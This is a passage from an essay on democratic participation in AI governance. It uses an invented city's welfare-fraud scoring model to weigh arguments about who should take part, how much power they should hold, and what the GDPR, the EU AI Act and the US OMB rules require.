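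Maas and Moreno Inglés therefore want the law to require developers to work with an independent person trained in involving affected groups, who would advise on whom to include and check that developers took the groups' input into account. Developers would have to disclose what participants told them and how they used it, and participants could challenge that account. The EU's AI Act falls well short of this. Its recitals encourage companies to involve stakeholders, but phrases such as "when relevant" and "where appropriate" leave the choice largely to the companies. For Maas and Moreno Inglés, real control would also include being able to refuse a system altogether. They doubt that rules for individual projects can achieve much while a few corporations own most of the computing power that AI needs, so they suggest exploring cooperatives and other forms of shared ownership.

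The comparison with a dictator is fair only if nothing else restrains the developers. Officials in the invented city answer to courts, a council and perhaps an appeals body, so their power over claimants is not wholly arbitrary even if they never consult anyone. In other settings, people can protect themselves by leaving. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant whose designers made it refuse to buy meat. The designers coerce nobody if users can easily switch assistants or go to the shop themselves, but they might if everyone had to shop through that assistant. Having many systems with different values to choose from may therefore protect people from this kind of coercion without any democratic procedure.

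The non-domination argument is much stronger for benefits claimants than for most users of an app, because claimants can't switch to another benefits office. But it is an argument for enforceable control, and participation in design is only one form of that. If a claimant's payments stop, a right to a prompt appeal might protect them more than having other claimants on a committee.

### Where the arguments come apart

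Suppose that experts could predict perfectly what claimants would say about any plan. The city would learn nothing by asking them, so the epistemic argument would give it no reason to ask. The relational argument still would, because officials who read a prediction of your objection have not listened to you or answered you. A judge who could predict a defendant's speech word for word would still wrong him by passing sentence before he had spoken. The non-domination argument would also still apply, because officials could ignore the predictions or stop making them, and claimants would have no way to prevent it.

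The arguments can also conflict. Suppose claimants have a legal veto over the model, and officials resent this and refuse to explain anything to them. The veto stops officials from forcing the model on claimants, but the officials still aren't treating them as equals. Without an explanation, claimants might also veto a change that would have spared hundreds of them an investigation.

Experts might claim that they can settle even disputes about values without asking anyone. Steingrüber and Baum discuss a rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which the philosophers MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend. A decision-maker lists the moral views she takes seriously and gives each a probability. She scores every option under each view, multiplies each score by that view's probability and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose an official is 60 percent confident in a view that gives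 the low threshold 10 points, and 40 percent confident in one that gives it minus 20. Both views give the high threshold zero. The low threshold then scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, so she chooses the high one.

Steingrüber and Baum think experts might justify their choices with a rule of this kind. It would be more disciplined than guesswork. But if the official were 70 percent confident in the first view, the low threshold would score +1 and she would choose it instead. Claimants could reasonably ask why the city should investigate more of them because one official has become slightly more confident in a moral theory.

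Democratic procedures only partly avoid this problem. They need rules about who votes and what counts as a fair discussion, and Steingrüber and Baum point out that some people may reasonably reject those rules too. People who disagree deeply may also agree only on principles too thin to regulate a system. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with participation, at least for some uses of AI.

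### Himmelreich's case against broad participation

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, one of the most prominent critics, opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from development to deployment. He would still make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, and Maas and Moreno Inglés note that he endorses a deliberative approach to governing AI. But he disputes the assumption that broader and deeper participation is the way to achieve democratic control.

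Participation takes time and money, and it may lead to worse decisions. The burden is also unfair. Wielinga and Buijsman quote the observation that the most marginalised people lack the time, money, social connections or freedom to organise effectively. A process meant to help them may therefore mostly involve people who are better off.

Because the burdens are heavy, Himmelreich asks what could justify them. As Maas and Moreno Inglés summarise his argument, democratic legitimation may be justified when an institution coerces people, has pervasive effects on their lives or involves them in systems of cooperation. States do all of these things, but he argues that AI does none of them by itself. A fraud score helps to coerce claimants only because the benefits office already has coercive power. He attributes the pervasive effects to underlying social structures, and holds that AI neither creates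 nor extends people's involvement in systems of cooperation. He concludes that the case for democratising AI is weak.

He also considers the demand redundant, because existing institutions already govern much of what AI does. He thinks broad participation is morally short-sighted and creates oversights of its own. (The public might argue passionately about facial recognition and never notice a dull program that schedules debt repayments.) Finally, he thinks broad participation is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt the demand. If hiring software discriminates against women, for example, involving more people in decisions about it may not stop the discrimination.

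### How far the replies succeed

Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that participation is expensive and that involving everyone would be neither practical nor desirable. They would involve representative groups instead. If each of the invented city's 10,000 claimants gave two hours, the total would be 20,000 hours, roughly what a full-time employee works in twelve years. Forty claimants giving ten hours each would give 400 hours in total. Paying them, as Wielinga and Buijsman suggest, would make it easier for poorer claimants to take part.

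*The urban right to AI* (2026) adds that cities already pay for public consultation on physical infrastructure, and could do the same for AI systems in proportion to their risks. It recommends comparing the cost of participation with the cost of a harmful or illegitimate system. That comparison is useful only if participation would have prevented the harm, which the city can't assume.

Maas and Moreno Inglés's reply on coercion is less convincing. They concede that a single application may create no new coercion, but argue that citizens of digital societies can't opt out of AI altogether because medicine, finance and the courts have come to rely on it. This is a very broad use of "coercion". People can't opt out of written records either, but it doesn't follow that they should help design the equipment used to store them.

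Their argument about pervasive effects is stronger. Designers decide what a "fair" score is, and the institution that buys the system applies their decision to everyone, so the effects do not come from the institution alone. Wielinga and Buijsman make a similar point about search engines and social networks, which could not exist or influence so many people without their algorithms. Himmelreich could accept all this and reply that if we can't separate the technology from the institution, perhaps we should make the institution more democratic, which is roughly what he proposes.

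Stone and Mittelstadt avoid this difficulty because they hold that any new power relation, coercive or not, needs legitimation. This seems right, and it defeats the claim that AI raises no new question of legitimacy. But it doesn't show that the people a system scores should help design it. Stone and Mittelstadt explicitly side with Himmelreich in preferring existing legislatures and regulators.

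Whether those institutions make further participation redundant depends on how much they decide. Wielinga and Buijsman imagine a law that permits only generative AI systems that watermark their output. Such a law would not show that the public had agreed to let companies replace translators with AI. Wherever the law leaves room for choices that dominate people, they want further democratic decisions. This could easily demand too much, because every law leaves most things unaddressed, and legislators sometimes leave a matter open so that people can decide it for themselves. The reply is much more convincing for the fraud model. If the council approved "a risk-scoring tool" and the vendor then set the threshold, the vendor, whom voters cannot remove, has decided how many blameless claimants the city will investigate.

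Wielinga and Buijsman also answer the charge that democratisation is the wrong remedy. They expect a process that effectively represents oppressed groups to help against discrimination, though they allow that other methods might work better. More importantly, they reply that the objection concerns outcomes, while their own argument also concerns how institutions treat people. They are right, but a city with little money must still decide whether to spend it on hearing claimants or on hiring caseworkers who would catch more mistakes, and it can't judge from the relational argument alone how much a hearing is worth.

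Part of the dispute arises because the slogan "democratizing AI" is vague. Lin, in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, distinguishes making AI available to more users, getting more people to help develop it, and bringing it under democratic governance. Himmelreich's critique concerns only the last of these, and mainly direct and broad participation in it. Lin warns of "democracy washing", in which the general label protects particular practices from scrutiny. A company could call a cheap chatbot democratic even though its customers have no say in how it works. The earlier *Power to the People?* (2022) is closer to Himmelreich's position. It warns that participatory exercises organised by private companies cannot replace democratic politics and should not be meant to.

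Recent philosophical work has narrowed the disagreement without ending it. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, want AI to be democratically legitimate, but worry that wider participation would be costly and inefficient and would burden participants heavily. They propose indirect democratic oversight instead, but would still like decision subjects to be able to contest outcomes directly, and they suggest that AI might make it easier for people to deliberate together. On the other side, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight common sceptical arguments they regard as misconceptions, while accepting that democratisation may have real drawbacks. *The urban right to AI* defends a strong role for residents but limits it to setting objectives, constraints and acceptable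 risks, within which experts work. It also concedes that organised interests can capture participatory bodies.

Himmelreich's objections are convincing against asking everyone to take part in everything, and against participation in a workflow that gives nobody new power, such as a program that adds up the points on the city's old paper checklist. They are much weaker when a workflow creates a new power over people who can't leave and whom the majority can easily outvote. Even then, an official should decide what participation is for before inviting anyone. If the city only wants to know why claimants change address so often, it can interview some of them next week. If it wants to assure claimants that officials can't simply ignore them, it will have to give up some of its freedom to decide, and it should do so before signing the contract.

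## Choosing who takes part

Suppose the invented city decides, before it signs the contract, to give up some control over the fraud model's threshold. To hold a vote on who should get that control, which might seem the fair way to choose, the city would first have to decide who could vote. An electorate of all 500,000 adults might well keep the control for all adults, and one of only the 10,000 claimants might keep it for claimants. Another vote to choose between these two electorates would raise the same question.

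Political theorists call this the boundary problem. *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (Abizadeh 2008) follows Frederick Whelan's argument that a democratic procedure can't settle who belongs to the group, because it needs a group before it can start. In practice, an existing authority usually decides who belongs. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues 2024) describes a 2013 Indian law that requires the consent of 80 percent of affected families for some acquisitions of land for private companies. The national legislature thus gave a small group the power to refuse. The invented city's council could do the same for claimants, but it would need a reason to choose them over everyone else that doesn't depend on a vote.

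The council might prefer to leave the electorate as it is. Goodin (2011) points out in *Democratically Binding* that if any existing electorate were as democratic as any other, a country where one person in a thousand can vote would be no less democratic than one where every adult can. It would also have been a mistake to demand votes for women in the name of democracy.

### Everyone whom the decision affects

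Goodin defends the all-affected principle, which holds that people should be able to influence collective decisions that affect them. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) trace its appeal to its simplicity. Goodin's very broad version includes everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. A version limited to people affected by the actual decision would be circular, because who is affected depends on the outcome, which depends on who votes. For example, lowering the threshold would affect hundreds of people whom keeping it would not, and the city must decide who may vote before it knows which option wins.

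Claimants easily qualify under this principle. So do their children, who may go without if payments stop by mistake, the caseworkers whose workload depends on the threshold, and the taxpayers who pay for both fraud and investigations. But landlords whose tenants might miss the rent also qualify, as do people who may lose their jobs next year and need benefits themselves. Goodin accepts this implication and thinks that, ideally, everyone in the world would have a vote on everything.

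Goodin considers it harmless to include people with nothing at stake. If people vote purely on their interests, those without any will vote at random, and random votes make no difference to the result. If the city's other 490,000 adults tossed coins, the gap between the two sides would typically be around 700 votes. If the 10,000 claimants split 60 to 40, they would have a margin of 2,000, so their majority would nearly always win. But the argument fails if the other adults lean even slightly the same way. If 51 percent of them distrust claimants and vote for the low threshold, they have a margin of 9,800 votes, almost enough to cancel a unanimous vote by the claimants. Goodin acknowledges that non-random votes would be a problem, and people with nothing at stake often have firm opinions about welfare fraud.

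Children can't vote, so somebody must speak for them. Goodin thinks parents usually make good guardians because they know their children and want them to do well, though he suspects grandparents would be more impartial. In the case of the fraud model, a claimant and her children mostly have the same interests, since they all live on the same payments.

The political philosopher David Miller questions whether having an interest in a decision gives anyone a right to help make it. In his chapter of *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022), he observes that job applicants care a great deal about what a selection committee decides, but nobody thinks they should sit on the committee. The same is true of employees whose firm is bidding for a government contract. Likewise, the vendor's engineers may lose their jobs if the invented city cancels its order, but the city should not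 give them a vote on whether to cancel. Miller thinks people can usually demand only that decision-makers duly consider their interests. He also warns that a vote may not help those who receive it, because an existing majority may carry on as before or harden its position when newcomers challenge it.

### Only the people subject to it

Abizadeh relies on a narrower principle, that a state owes a democratic justification to everyone it coerces, whether by using force or by threatening penalties. Coercion subjects people to someone else's will, however well the state treats them. Abizadeh adds that these people must be able to take part in the process themselves, as free and equal persons, and that a good argument on their behalf isn't enough. He leaves open whether they could take part through representatives. Writing about border control, he concludes that foreigners are entitled to a say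 in border policy because states use force to keep them out. He does not reject the all-affected principle, but he can reach this conclusion without it.

Claimants in the invented city clearly seem to qualify. Officials can demand their bank statements and stop their payments if they refuse, and all 10,000 claimants face this threat, including those the model never flags. The threat seems coercive even though the city would only stop giving them something, because a claimant who has a legal right to the money, and nothing else to live on, will do what the official tells her.

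Taxpayers have a weaker claim under this principle. The city forces them to pay taxes, which entitles them to a say over taxes and spending, but it doesn't score them for fraud. Caseworkers must follow the workflow's rules, though they agreed to do the job and can leave it. The principle is least clear about children, who may suffer most from a mistake. An investigator may search their home, but nobody orders them to do anything.

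Miller generally prefers the all-subjected principle, because people who live under enforceable rules risk domination and a vote gives them some protection. But he finds it too narrow in some cases. A residents' association that plants trees and repaints buildings coerces nobody, yet the residents should surely be able to take part. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating subjection as one way of being affected. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) concludes that neither the all-subjected nor the all-affected principle settles every case.

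Miller thinks the debate has focused too much on who votes, when it also matters whom a decision applies to and which questions a body may decide. The invented city could separate the claims of taxpayers and claimants by assigning different questions to different bodies. The elected council could keep control of the fraud-prevention budget, while a body on which claimants have real influence decides when an investigator may visit someone's home. The threshold is harder to assign, because it determines both how much taxpayers lose to fraud and how many innocent people officials investigate.

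Abizadeh holds that people must take part on terms consistent with their freedom and equality. This rules out an entrenched majority that imposes laws on a permanent minority without giving reasons, so adding claimants to a large electorate would not be enough on its own.

### Influence in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. A stake is the difference the decision makes to someone's interests, so strong feelings about benefit fraud would not alone give anyone more power. Equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a general election. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people who are barely affected overrule people with a great deal to lose.

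A simple theorem about choices between two options, *x* and *y*, supports weighting votes by each person's stake in the decision. Let *I*(*x*) measure how well a person's interests fare under *x*, and let *f* be a function that gives extra importance to gains for people who are badly off. Each person's vote is weighted by |*f*(*I*(*x*)) − *f*(*I*(*y*))|. If everyone votes according to their interests, the winning option is always the one with the larger total of *f*(*I*) across the population. Suppose a plan makes two taxpayers 1 unit better off each and one claimant 5 units worse off, measured after applying *f*. Ordinary majority rule would pass the plan by two votes to one, but weighted voting would reject it by 5 to 2.

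Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that measuring stakes this precisely would not by itself identify the best decision, because a weight shows how much a decision matters to someone but not which option they favour. Some claimants, for example, might well want a low threshold because other people's fraud gives all claimants a bad name.

The weights are nevertheless hard to set. Suppose each fraudulent claimant costs the invented city $5,000 a year. Moving to the low threshold catches 90 more of them and saves $450,000, or 90 cents per adult. It also puts 710 more of the 9,700 blameless claimants under investigation, raising each one's risk by about 7 percentage points. If an investigation does $200 worth of harm, a blameless claimant expects to lose about $15, roughly 16 times what a typical resident gains. If it delays her rent and does $1,000 worth of harm, she expects to lose about $73, or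 81 times as much. Counting all claimants as blameless for simplicity would give them about a quarter of the voting weight in the first case and 62 percent in the second. Whoever estimates the harm of an investigation may therefore decide the vote in advance, even though that harm is a large part of what the voters disagree about.

The 300 fraudulent claimants have the largest financial stakes, since each could lose thousands of dollars. Brighouse and Fleurbaey tie how interests are measured to a theory of social justice, which would presumably let the city ignore the claimants' interest in keeping money they have no right to. But the city doesn't know who these claimants are, so it can't reduce their weights without reducing everyone's.

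Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give caseworkers no extra votes for their expertise, though caseworkers could still gain influence by persuading voters. They would give children's share of power to trustees, but not always to parents, because parents may understand a child's immediate needs without being especially good judges of her long-term political interests. On the main political issues, they would spread the representation of children across the whole electorate. But a parent seems the better choice when a decision could stop the family's income next month.

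In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss a rival proposal by Goodin and Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power and let them divide it between decisions as they like. A claimant could then use most of hers on decisions about the fraud model, and no official would have to estimate her stake. But a resident who merely dislikes claimants could also use most of his voting power on those decisions.

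Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer their principle as a rough guideline, and the city can use it as one. Subjection is the clearest reason to give claimants some control, and their large stakes suggest they should have much more than 2 percent of it. Caseworkers, taxpayers and people who can speak for children should at least be heard.

### Who sits on the panel

The city can't explain error rates to half a million people, so it considers a panel of 50 adults chosen at random. Claimants are 2 percent of adults, so the panel would have one claimant on average. But the chance of having none is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. There is a 37 percent chance of exactly one, and only a 26 percent chance of two or more. The city would need a panel of 149 to be 95 percent sure of including at least one claimant.

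A lottery can be fair and still produce a panel without claimants. It gives every adult the same chance of a place, which is a good reason to use it when everyone has a similar stake. It also makes it hard for officials to pack the panel with their friends. But nobody authorised the members to speak for others, and nobody can remove them. A lone claimant on a panel of 50 would be in an especially odd position, because the other members might treat her experience as typical of 10,000 people.

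Reserving places ensures that enough claimants take part. The city could hold one lottery among claimants for 10 places and another among everyone else for the remaining 40. Claimants would have 20 percent of the seats, ten times their share of the population, which the city could justify because they have more at stake. They could compare experiences and correct one another. But the people most at risk might still be missing. If the model treats frequent moves as suspicious, and 1,000 of the 10,000 claimants move often between temporary addresses, there is a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) that none of those 1,000 would get one of the 10 places. The city could reserve places for them too, but it can't do this for every group, so somebody has to decide which differences among claimants justify reserved places.

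Elected delegates have a stronger claim to speak for other claimants than people chosen by lottery do, because claimants choose them and can replace them. They can also make commitments on claimants' behalf, which people chosen by lottery can't. But candidates would have to say publicly that they live on benefits, and those with the most free time and confidence would be most likely to stand. If 500 claimants voted and 260 chose the winner, she would have the active support of fewer than 3 percent of the people she represents, though that is still more authorisation than a lottery would give her.

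An advocacy group may already know which mistakes keep recurring, and its staff can criticise the benefits office without risking their own income. Choksi, Huda and colleagues worked with three organisations representing people with dwarfism or vision impairments, which were assembling photographs to improve how AI image generators depict disabled people (*Terms of Care*, 2026). A project lead at each organisation consulted members and made all final decisions about its dataset's structure and content. Two of the three leads belonged to the disability community they represented. These communities relied heavily on trust and long-standing relationships, which may give a lead authority that no document records. An outsider can't easily check that authority, so a city that invites such a group should ask how its members can overrule the person it sends. It should also ask whom the group leaves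 out, since a charity for disabled claimants may know little about single parents.

Social workers and lawyers can report what they have seen, but their knowledge does not entitle them to speak for claimants, just as a caseworker's expertise does not entitle her to extra votes. Officials may still want to invite them instead of claimants. Professionals stood in for families in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the child welfare agency uses a risk-scoring algorithm.

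### Why anyone else should accept the panel's decision

However the city fills the panel's 50 places, 499,950 adults will not be on it. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that people left off such a panel have no good reason to defer to its members. A random panel may resemble the public when it first meets. Its members then hear evidence and argue with one another, and some change their minds. The organisers want this, but it means the panel may no longer think as the public does.

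Suppose the panel begins 30 to 20 in favour of the low threshold and ends 35 to 15 in favour of the high one. A resident outside the panel who prefers the low threshold can't tell whether she would have changed her mind, because 15 members heard the same evidence and still disagreed with the majority. If the panel's decision is binding, she must live with a rule made by people whom she did not choose, cannot remove and had no chance to persuade. Claimants outside the panel, who have more to lose, could make the same complaint.

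Juries and legislatures, small groups to which people defer all the time, give defenders of panels only limited support. A jury applies a law to one case, while this panel would make a rule for thousands, and voters can remove legislators. Publishing the panel's reasons would help by letting everyone else judge them, but a resident persuaded by those reasons is agreeing with an argument and doesn't need to defer to anybody. Lafont herself welcomes panels whose findings inform a wider public debate.

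A more promising reply is that busy people have to trust someone. A resident who will never read a report on error rates may reasonably trust 50 ordinary people with nothing to sell more than she trusts the vendor. This gives her some reason to believe the panel, if it heard both sides and included enough claimants to notice what the others would miss, but it doesn't give the panel a right to bind her. The elected council could give the panel that right by authorising it and keeping the power to overrule it, although claimants would then again depend partly on politicians whom the other 98 percent can elect without them.

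Lafont's objection therefore counts heavily against a panel that has the final word and much less against one that advises. It also applies less to delegates whom claimants elect, at least as far as claimants are concerned. The city should also compare the panel with the alternative. If the vendor's engineers would otherwise set the threshold on their own, residents have even less reason to defer to them than to the panel.

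### The burdens of taking part

The figures for the random panel assume that everyone the city invites turns up. If claimants accept at half the rate of other people, they will make up about 1 percent of those who come, and the chance of a panel without claimants will rise from 36 to 60 percent. Irregular shifts, poor health or a child nobody else can look after might easily cause a gap of this size. Reserved places guarantee that some claimants attend, but perhaps only those whose lives are stable enough to allow it. The city could replace people who drop out with others like them, as long as it records who left and why.

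Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that low turnout sometimes has a good effect. If 60 percent of voters have little at stake and many of them stay home, the 40 percent with a lot at stake can win, as they would have with weighted votes. The invented city can't rely on this, because even if every claimant voted the same way, they would win only if fewer than about 2 percent of the other adults voted against them. On a panel, the people with the most at stake may find it hardest to attend.

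Taking part can be a lot of work. Each organisation in the study by Choksi and colleagues had to collect and annotate 400 photographs, take part in interviews and help design a licence for the data. All three signed contracts that included financial support for their time. A fee helps claimants on the city's panel only if the benefits office doesn't count it as income. If the office deducts the fee from a claimant's next payment, she has worked for nothing, and she may even have created a discrepancy in her records that the fraud model flags. Money paid to an advocacy group may also never reach the members who give up their evenings to take part.

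Claimants also depend on the agency that wants their opinion. Even one with nothing to hide may wonder whether her next review will be stricter if she calls the model cruel. Brighouse and Fleurbaey count threats among illegitimate influences, but a claimant may keep quiet because of a threat she only imagines. If the panel then approves the model with little criticism, the city will not know whether the panel's members were satisfied or afraid to object.

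An independent organisation could reduce the pressure by recruiting the members, paying them and keeping their names from the benefits office. The city could also promise in writing not to use members' statements in any investigation, and let them leave at any time without giving a reason. Caseworkers need similar protection because the agency employs them. A caseworker who admits that she approves each flag within seconds could lose her job, so the panel may learn more from her union than from her.

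## Giving participants power and combining their views

Even if a claimant can call the model cruel without risking her payments, the invented city may not have to act on her answer. Her power depends on what the city must do with that answer. It also depends on how the city combines her answer with everyone else's, since the same opinions can lead to different decisions under different voting rules.

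### Power at each stage of the workflow

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its urban programmes, published a "ladder of citizen participation" with eight rungs. On the lowest two, officials claim to involve people but manipulate them or try to cure them of their complaints. On the next three, officials inform people, consult them, or placate them with a few seats on a committee that others control. On the top three, people share decisions with officials, hold delegated power over some decisions, or control them outright. Maas and Moreno Inglés think participation empowers people only on these top rungs.

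Four levels of participation are enough to describe most AI workflows: informing, consulting, sharing a decision and controlling it. The levels differ in what happens when officials and participants disagree. Suppose the city's officials want the low threshold and claimants want the high one. If the city only informs claimants, it can adopt the low threshold anyway. If it consults them, it can still adopt the low threshold, but it has to hear their objections first. If the two sides share the decision, neither can set a threshold without the other's agreement. If claimants control the decision, the city uses the high threshold.

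A shared decision also needs a rule for deadlock, and that rule can heavily favour one side. If the low threshold stays in force until both sides agree on another, officials can keep it by refusing to agree. If the city may not run the model until both sides agree on a threshold, claimants can keep the model from running by refusing to agree.

Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, use a scale similar to the ladder, which runs from consulting participants, through including them and collaborating with them, to letting them own the design process. They don't assume that ownership is the right goal for every project, although the ladder can make it seem that higher is always better. Their caution makes sense in the invented city, where taxpayers also have a claim to some say over the threshold. A committee of claimants also shouldn't decide whether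 officials investigate a particular neighbour.

The city can give claimants different amounts of power at different stages. If they shared control of the program's purpose, they could insist that it also look for people whom the city underpays. If they could veto features, they could stop the model from counting changes of address. When designers choose a target variable, the city might only need to consult claimants about which past investigations seemed unfair, because turning their answers into usable data is technical work. Claimants could design most of the appeal form, since they know which facts the current one leaves no room for. If the city promises "participation in the model" without specifying claimants' power at each stage, they will know very little about what they can change.

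People could control every detail of a model and still be unable to prevent its use, so the power to refuse it needs separate attention. The city could give claimants a permanent veto, or a weaker power to delay the model until the elected council has debated their objections in public. It could also leave that power to elected politicians, as Oakland, California, does with an ordinance that requires the council's approval for surveillance technology.

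The timing of a veto also matters. A veto that claimants can use only once, before the city buys the model, won't help them if the pilot then flags twice as many people as the vendor predicted. They would need a second chance to refuse after the pilot, and the contract would have to let the city cancel at that point.

### What past projects let participants change

Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers whose authors reported using participatory methods to design an AI system, and interviewed 12 of those authors. The review is from 2023, so it is best read as a history of the field's early practice. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, such as the way a system explains its output, but only 8 let them influence the model itself, such as its features, what it optimises or its decision threshold. In 74 projects, the project leads chose most of the participants.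 Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 asked only once. Only 3 of the 80 kept community members involved from beginning to end. One interviewee said, "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," and added that this was still better than nothing.

None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI. This is partly because the reviewers looked for papers about designing AI systems. If residents had persuaded a city to abandon its plans early, there might have been no design to write about. We therefore can't use the review to estimate how often affected people stop a system, but it does show that researchers could call a project participatory without giving anyone that power.

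The interviews suggest one reason. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier report on the same research, found that legislation had required some public agencies to use risk assessment tools, so the agencies could ask people how to use the tools but not whether to use them. Such a consultation need not be a sham, because an elected legislature may have been entitled to make the larger decision. But the agency should tell participants about this limit before they start, so that those who want to stop the system can take their case to the legislature instead of spending time on a consultation that can't stop it.

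### Legal duties to consult

More laws now give affected groups some role in governing AI. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, trace this to an odd alliance between communities that had suffered from surveillance and biased software and wanted control over it, and regulators who increasingly wanted organisations to assess and manage their own risks. Both aims are reasons to consult affected groups, but regulators who want risks managed have no particular reason to let those groups reject a system. Kaminski and Malgieri find that the resulting provisions are often vague about procedure and help organisations manage a system's risks more than they help people avoid the system.

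The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires an organisation to assess the impact before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. Under Article 35(9), the organisation must seek the views of the people whose data it will use, or of their representatives, but only "where appropriate" and without compromising commercial interests, public interests or security. It can therefore ask nobody if it can argue that asking would be inappropriate. Guidance from European data protection authorities in 2017 made this a little harder by advising organisations to record their reasons if they ask nobody or go ahead against the views of the people they asked. The people affected could dispute those reasons if they saw them, but the GDPR doesn't oblige the organisation to publish the assessment.

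Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organizations to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, how humans will oversee the system and how people can complain. The article doesn't require them to consult the people affected, although a recital suggests that they could.

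That duty has not yet taken effect. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, including decisions about public benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, the GDPR is the only one of these two laws that would require a European city even to consider asking claimants for their views.

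American federal agencies briefly had a stricter duty. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies run, issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The office told agencies to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, about AI that affects people's rights, and to use the feedback in their decisions. Agencies were not supposed to use the AI if the feedback led them to conclude that it would do more harm than good. This came closer to a power of refusal than anything in the two European laws, but the communities had no veto because the agency drew the conclusion itself.

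The memorandum also made exceptions for fraud checks. An agency did not have to consult the people it was investigating, though OMB suggested that it might consult a representative group. It also did not have to let people opt out of AI used only to prevent, detect or investigate fraud. Someone who is cheating would gladly opt out, but the exceptions also applied to the great majority of claimants, who aren't cheating and have nothing to gain by warning a fraudster.

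FAS, an American science policy organisation, notes that OMB replaced M-24-10 with a new memorandum, M-25-21, in 2025. Agencies must now give "end users and the public" an option to submit feedback, "where appropriate", and use that feedback in decisions about the AI. They no longer have to seek out affected communities, and OMB has removed the sentence about AI that does more harm than good. The recommended methods still include public hearings but no longer include outreach to federal employees' unions. An agency could probably meet the requirement with a comment form on its website, which claimants who have never heard of the model won't fill in.

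Even this duty applies only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI for detecting benefit fraud is high-impact, but an official can give written reasons why a particular system is not. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the duty after a written risk assessment, or certify a small, short pilot, which is then largely exempt. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and its justification.

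In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, advised other agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is not high-impact in most cases, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). It reasoned that the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence and logic before adopting it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can strongly affect who gets a job and still escape the safeguards required for high-impact AI. If the invented city were a federal agency, it might use OPM's reasoning because caseworkers check every flag. But caseworkers who approve a flag within seconds have not independently reviewed it, so the city would first have to find out how they work.

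All these rules require consultation at most. Kaminski and Malgieri would go further and give affected groups a right to contest a system already in use, with real consequences for its design or future. This would suit claimants well, because they may find it hard to predict a model's effects on them from a technical description but learn quickly once it stops their payments.

### How objections changed the rule for kidneys

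Objections can matter even when the people who make them have no formal say in the decision. David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how the United States changed its rule for allocating kidneys from deceased donors. Because kidneys are always scarce, an algorithm ranks the patients who could receive each one. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which writes the rule under federal oversight, spent about ten years replacing a version that relied mostly on how long patients had waited.

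In 2007, the network's kidney committee discussed an early proposal at a public forum in Dallas. The proposal relied heavily on an estimate called "life years from transplant", the extra time a patient could expect to live with a new kidney rather than on dialysis. A kidney usually adds more years to the life of a healthy 30-year-old than to that of a 65-year-old, so the proposal would have gained more years of life in total while moving many older patients down the list. The committee gave up the idea after patients and doctors objected that it was unfair to older people and some doubted that anyone could predict survival well enough to rank patients by it.

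In 2011 the committee suggested a compromise. The best 20 percent of kidneys would go to the patients likely to live longest with them, and most of the others would go to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Federal civil rights officials doubted whether matching by age was legal, and the committee dropped that part too.

The final rule took effect in December 2014. It gives priority for the top 20 percent of kidneys to the 20 percent of adult patients with the longest expected survival, and it relies much more on waiting time for the other kidneys. The network also began to count waiting time from the day a patient started dialysis, even if the patient joined the list years later. This helped patients whose doctors had referred them late, a group that was disproportionately Black.

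Arnstein would probably call most of this consultation. A committee of mostly transplant professionals wrote each proposal, and the network's board approved the final version. Yet the objectors got much of what they wanted, partly because the network published simulations of who would gain and lose under each proposal, which gave patients something specific to object to. The process was slow, and few dialysis patients can easily travel to a forum in another city. Public objections also weren't the only reason the proposals changed, since the plan to match by age ran into a legal obstacle.

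### From individual judgements to a food-donation rule

The kidney committee itself turned people's objections into a formula. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried to let participants build the formula. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that collects surplus food from shops and other donors. Its staff decided which charity should get each donation, and volunteers drove the food there. Staff often chose whichever charity was convenient, so 20 percent of the recipient organisations got 70 percent of the donations. Sending more food to poorer neighbourhoods might have meant longer drives, so the nonprofit had to decide how much distance mattered compared with need.

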